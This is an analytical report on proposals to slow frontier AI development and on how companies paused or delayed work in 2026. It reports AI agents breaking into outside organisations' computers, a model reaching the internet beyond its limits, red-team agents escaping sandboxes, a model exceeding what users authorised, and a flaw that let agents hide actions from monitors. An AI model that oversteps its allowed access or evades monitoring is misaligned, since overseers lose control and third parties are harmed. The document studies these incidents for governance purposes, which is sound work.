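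One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario should at least list its political assumptions. By 2028, politicians in the scenario have accepted that superintelligence is coming and that any policy on it must involve China, whereas many real politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also found it strange that the US government never takes over the AI companies. A government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China probably wouldn't leave it in private hands, and voters who dislike the companies might welcome a takeover.

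### The commercial race after the deal

The companies in *AI 2040* stay private and still compete for customers on price, reliability and useful products, much as in an ordinary market. None can win by building a much more powerful system first, because the limit rises for everyone at once and a company's rivals can read its research.

The companies that were ahead lose the most from this arrangement. After spending enormous sums on their lead, they have to let dozens of others catch up, including Chinese companies. They would have good reason to lobby against the deal, probably by warning about China.

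Plan A may have another problem. In the 2013 model of racing teams, a leader whose rivals can see its capability takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. With enmity at 0.4, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.02 allows only 0.05. Two of Plan A's principles are to publish everyone's research and to help those behind catch up. Without any other rules, these would push the lead towards zero, where the model's leader takes the fewest precautions.

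Verification addresses this as long as the deal lasts. The model has no enforcer, but under Plan A inspectors can detect a forbidden training run and governments can stop it, so a company can't speed up by being less careful. If the deal collapsed, the world would have dozens of evenly matched companies, all aware of how close the others were, and far more chips than before. The other three principles therefore depend on the fourth.

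### How the deal might fail

The authors don't expect the agreement to last forever. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls its collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly and compares the agreement with earlier arms control deals. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years in practice.

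The Iranian case is an especially relevant problem for this story because the United States withdrew from that deal after a change of president. *AI 2040* depicts the US government as wise throughout, but a deal made in the late 2020s would have to survive at least the elections of 2032 and 2036.

Alexander lists a secret project as the next danger, followed by technical progress. Today's most dangerous training needs a giant data centre, but better chips and algorithms might eventually make it possible with equipment a university could afford. Inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to do it. All three dangers grow with time, so Plan A uses the delay for a deliberate research programme and aims to finish within a decade or two.

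### Would a stricter halt be better?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, wants a much stricter agreement. Its draft would halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) explains that the draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetical operations they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require declaration and approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the proposed limit.

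*AI 2040* includes a shorter scenario, Plan S, along similar lines. Supporters of this approach hope to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

The choice depends partly on whether the agreement or the attempt to align AI would fail first. If a treaty will probably last 15 years, a plan that needs 30 years ends in another race before alignment is solved. If 15 years of research by powerful but untrusted AI systems wouldn't solve alignment, Plan A fails even if everyone obeys it.

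People also disagree about what to do with the extra decades. One reader wanted to use them to make humans more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. The author replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

Another critic in that discussion objected to publishing research because someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and publication would give it to everyone. The critic wanted to make spreading such knowledge a crime and to have American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. A participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could secretly run it, so neither could trust the other. The author was open to tighter restrictions but feared that they would make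 it harder for the public to judge the danger.

Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but it lets the chip supply grow. A breakthrough would therefore be more dangerous, because there would be more hardware to run it on. A contributor from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, preferred to restrict chips heavily and let algorithm research continue more slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That version would leave less computing power for a sudden sprint, but it would also give up much of the growth that Plan A offers voters and other countries.

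### Does it concentrate power, and what if AI stalls?

Several critics compared the chip controls to a global surveillance state. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that they resemble American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules require factories, buyers and storage sites to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. Alexander expects the controls to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year.

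This is a good answer to the worry that police will search people's laptops, because the rules apply to factories and data centres. It is less reassuring about the power of the two governments. Washington and Beijing could each halt chips that the whole world had come to rely on, whereas no pharmacist can stop another country's medicine from working. Public research and dozens of companies limit what any one firm can do, but they don't give Brazil or India a say in what the two governments decide.

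Other readers asked what happens if AI progress is about to slow down anyway. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that a deliberate slowdown would then delay useful inventions for no reason and weaken the best tool for dealing with problems such as falling productivity. Another answered that even if AI never tried to take over, it could still concentrate power or gradually push people out of decisions.

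The limit on capability would do little harm if AI progress stalled below it, since nobody would be trying to go further. The inspections and the loss of research privacy would still be drawbacks. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

### Starting without China

In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before any serious American regulation. A month after the story was published, and after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that in reality American regulation might come first. The US government could begin, with almost no preparation, by requiring its own companies to slow down.

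One option is to make companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Another is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This second option would be a small burden if AI turned out not to speed up AI research, so even someone who expected AI progress to stall might accept it.

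The AI Futures Project thinks the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar estimates, putting China six or seven months behind now and 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

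A domestic slowdown can therefore gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement might gain decades. In one illustration by the AI Futures Project, a race at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a good American scheme reduces this to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Under that scheme, three companies could each run a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which would combine to 40 per cent over 17 months.

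In November the group made two more specific proposals. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to look for misdescribed jobs and hidden chips. Lifland also warns against delaying only the training of new models, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay. That could cause a sudden leap when training resumed, or give China more to steal.

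A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explained how to use such reports to slow AI development. Companies would log every job on their chips and classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable. They would then move computing power from this capability work to customers and safety work. In an invented example, the share of computing power used for capability work falls from about two thirds to one fifth. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

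The audits would also have to be much stronger than simple logs. On a separate site for the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent. That difference would matter, but 21 per cent is still well below the two thirds in the example.

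Neither November proposal needs China's consent. American companies could begin the disclosures voluntarily, and each could then show its competitors that it was keeping a promise to slow down. But if only one company accepted the cap, it would lose ground to American rivals that might be only a month behind, so the cap needs an agreement among the companies or a law.

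## 2026: what companies and governments did when warning signs appeared

The November proposals by Lifland, Larsen and Dean would let a company prove to its competitors that it had slowed down. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each delayed or stopped some work without any such proof, despite having close rivals. Most of these decisions followed warning signs. During tests and training, some companies' AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers or got past the limits on their internet access.

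The events of 2026 are therefore only a partial test of stories in which a company ignores a warning because a rival is close. The AI systems of that year were much less capable than Alex or Agent-4, so a company that continued despite a warning was taking a smaller risk.

### February to June: a weaker promise and a late release

On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It made the change in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public account of how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

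A company with a lead can pause and stay first, so the new condition makes some sense. But it constrains a company least in a close race, which the failure stories treat as the most dangerous situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote nine months later that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the policy would seldom require Anthropic to pause.

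Anthropic was nevertheless holding back its strongest model, Mythos, which it called too dangerous for the public. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Other models, such as Opus 4.7, stayed on sale. Anthropic therefore seems to have sacrificed part of its lead for safety in the same months that it dropped its promise to do so.

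On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors, and called on the world's main AI laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering only days before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge is the sensible choice in Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, but it requires nothing of Anthropic if one rival refuses.

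Later that month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely offline for several weeks to comply. The shutdown was involuntary, but it showed that the US government can halt a leading company's product almost at once. The government used that power to keep the models from foreigners rather than to allow time for safety work.

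### August: OpenAI and Anthropic stop some training

OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company also moved resources to safety.

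The pause did not delay OpenAI's next product for long. The release began on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had meanwhile released Grok 4.6, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

Anthropic had found that its models, too, had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise, for several weeks.

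OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore holding back some work around the same time, which put each at less of a disadvantage for stopping. But each had its own incidents to deal with, so the overlap is weak evidence that either was copying the other. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

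### September: a broader stop, and a model that stayed on the shelf

Mark Zuckerberg disclosed in mid-September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Companies holding back their own unsafe models might make a general slowdown unnecessary, but only if every company finds the danger in time and is willing to delay.

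On 20 September, OpenAI suspended training, testing and much of the internal use of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. This was the broadest stop of the year. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

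OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, a competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still going on, whereas secrecy normally makes people doubt that a rival has stopped.

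Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI paused. Anthropic had probably planned the launch long before, but it didn't delay it in response to the pause.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This decision resembled the one in the failure stories more closely than the repair of a network did, because the fault was in the model's behaviour. But it was easier than OpenBrain's decision, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

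### November: Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning, before a company shapes the model's behaviour. He said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He added that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

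While it waited, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also postponed full internal use of one advanced model and paused general release of new ones until it could better detect misuse. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, so customers had recent models.

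Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that count is right, Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited, as rivals do in the stories.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research are exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor, and to give people time to study the new model first.

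In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait per model generation far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so the waits would add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540 days. In both cases, the actual delay would be shorter if researchers kept making progress with the previous model, as they presumably would.

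Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait when its competitors are free to continue, and asks for 60 to 90 days when a law would bind them too. The difference may be a rough measure of race pressure, but competition may not explain all of it, because Amodei presents the shorter wait as an experiment that may grow.

### The employees' letter and what "pacing" would mean

Individual companies were stopping for days or weeks, but many of their employees wanted something larger. In July they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei.

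The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown, though they weren't asking for one immediately. Arranging one requires a way to verify that it is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported several objections, the most awkward being that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The signatories have a partial answer, which is that if one company stops, its rivals can continue.

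The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, split the letter's case into three claims that could be tested separately: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and building the ability to slow down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim but found it less certain how much automation would speed up AI. As of August, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had seen no recent acceleration.

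In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If this is right, Anthropic lost about as much progress from six weeks of delay as it would earlier have lost from 12, at least on tasks of this kind.

IFP thought "pacing" was too vague to be a policy, so it proposed a conditional version. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or useful products. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on this rule, because a high threshold would have no effect if fast progress never came.

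One of IFP's five tests for any such policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries. The voluntary stops of 2026 all fail this test to some extent, because they disadvantaged the company that stopped. Several of IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to make a shared rule enforceable, for instance by building a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

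IFP's recommendations about China are in tension. It wants the United States to write joint guidelines with China for rapid AI progress, but also to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment to gain time and leverage from a longer lead. An official in Beijing may see the controls as proof that the guidelines are a trick. But a country further behind also has more to gain from an agreement, as China does in *AI 2040*.

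### Amodei's plan and his rivals' answers

Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

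He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
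2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised the same kind of access to OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but named no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also expressed support. Only Altman's reply included a promise that outsiders could later check.

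The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but added in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He also objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Unlike Musk's new company in 2023, Anthropic was already among the leaders, and rules that slow everyone equally tend to keep the leader in front. Amodei's self-interest and his stated fears therefore both favored such rules, though this doesn't make him insincere.

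### What the evaluators did

The companies partly kept their promise about evaluators. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its estimate of the speed-up a week later, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

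The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed this work but thought neither company had given evaluators the full access it had promised. He blamed the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, commercial competition limits even the inspections meant to restrain it, because a company that worries about a rival learning its methods will hide some of what an inspector needs to see.

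### The White House accord and Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and, on the 26th, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

Three days later he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei noted that it encouraged steps similar to his first one. It did not advance his second, since a company can have an auditor and a committee and still train new models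 as fast as it likes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on self-improving AI and include measures to slow frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

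Anthropic had asked for less in private, according to Tech Trenches. A draft bill it was offering to congressional staff leaked in October. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic official soon said the company would change this part. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more, but he names no bill or sponsor for his proposed speed limit.

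OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, with thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own progress on that measure. Doing so would reveal to competitors something about its position that companies usually conceal. The proposal does not specify a number for any threshold or who would enforce the limits.

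### The United States and China begin to talk

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks before their leaders met in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

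In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, confirmed that the US–China dialogue on AI had started. He said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and expected to compare ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, China.

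Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. But Washington will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI in November, as planned. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a limit on training or any means of inspection. The warning channel could make a war like the one in Clymer's story less likely, but it does much less about a race, since it helps only after something has gone wrong. The shared methods for testing models may matter more in the long run, because a joint limit would require both countries to agree on how capable a system is.

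The dialogue has nevertheless gone further than the diplomats in *AI 2027* get before 2028, and it began without a crisis between the two countries. At the time, China's state-run *Global Times* was calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global rule-making. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wants tighter chip controls alongside international coordination.

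### The reasons they gave for not slowing further

The people who made these decisions explained them at length, and their reasons are the most direct evidence about which race was influencing them.

When company leaders discussed the drawbacks of a particular pause, they talked about their competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI wrote that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wanted shared standards so that companies could make progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive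 disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Competition with China was one argument against stopping AI development altogether. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he had promised his plan wouldn't sacrifice the American lead, and that he backed controls on chips and stronger protection against theft. Trump's remark about winning is another example, though he might have been thinking of economic competition as much as military power.

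Other reasons to keep building AI would apply even without a rival. Amodei also opposes a full pause because he expects AI to cure diseases and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They value competition because it gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power. Zuckerberg apparently saw no need for a general slowdown.

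Amodei's figures support the view that American rivals constrained Anthropic more than Chinese ones did. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of China, and everyone else kept working at the same speed. A six-week delay would have used up almost half of the first lead but less than a quarter of the second. Anthropic could have waited about three months before losing first place in the US, and would still have been about three months ahead of China.

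Graylin estimates that China is two to three months behind, which would make the two races about equally close. Even then, competition with China would explain the limit on a pause only if Anthropic's American competitors also stopped, because otherwise one of them would keep the US ahead. The risk of losing to China is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause by the whole American industry than against a pause by one company.

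Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, questioned whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop alone, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Zvi asked a more revealing question, which was whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would, China is a real obstacle to stopping, but if not, he should give his other reasons more weight, because a treaty with China wouldn't change his mind.

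Stated reasons can mislead. A company that says a delay was costly looks more responsible, and one that mentions China may be hoping for government support, as in the lobbying that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues studied. But Anthropic's warning to investors is harder to dismiss as publicity, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Restraint or necessity?

In 2026, OpenAI suspended work on its best models for 11 days while Anthropic launched a new one, and Anthropic postponed a major training run while Google was reported to be releasing model after model. These delays don't fit the simplest race story, in which nobody stops while a rival is close. Neither company had a promise that others would wait, and both gave up much more than the companies in Cotra's story and in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

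But the stops were short or partial, and many would have made sense for a company that cared only about its own interests.

| What stopped | For how long | A self-interested reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | About four months | Blame or lawsuits if customers misused it |
| Some OpenAI training in August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Another break-in could bring tougher regulation |
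| Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | The models had already harmed outsiders |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's best models in September | 11 days | The company couldn't contain its own systems |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced with the decision | Customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A stolen model would help competitors |

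Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was examining the whole industry. A senator had opened his own inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. A company under investigation has an extra reason to look careful, because a pause costs less than a penalty.

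Anthropic's share offering makes its motives even harder to judge. It disclosed the pretraining delay to investors on 26 October as a risk to its business, and its shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible conduct. The shares rose by about 7 per cent that day, though index funds also had to buy them then. A company can slow down for a while without losing much if investors reward caution, which would make race pressure weaker than the stories assume. But if investors reward only the appearance of caution, a company gains most by announcing a delay it would have had anyway.

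Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for restraint, because no incident forced it. It is also the hardest to check. Nobody outside the company saw the November start date, and nobody outside may see the new one. Telling restraint from necessity would take several kinds of evidence that only the companies have:

- The schedule before the decision. Late chips or unfinished data could also have delayed a training run.
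- What the company's computers did during the stop. If it moved them to another project that made AI more capable, it hardly slowed down.
- What its leaders believed about their rivals that day. Six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that thinks it is a year ahead, and a large one for a company that thinks it is a month ahead.
- What lawyers, officials and large customers had told it. A company that expects a ban or a lawsuit may only be stopping before someone makes it stop.

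Embedded evaluators could supply the first two if companies let them publish their findings, and disclosures like those Lifland proposes would help with the second. The other two would require internal messages, which usually become public only through a court case or a leak.

Anthropic has also promised to extend its delay if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January. Extending it while OpenAI and Google were releasing stronger models would be better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay, especially if an evaluator had seen Anthropic's definition of "good enough" beforehand.
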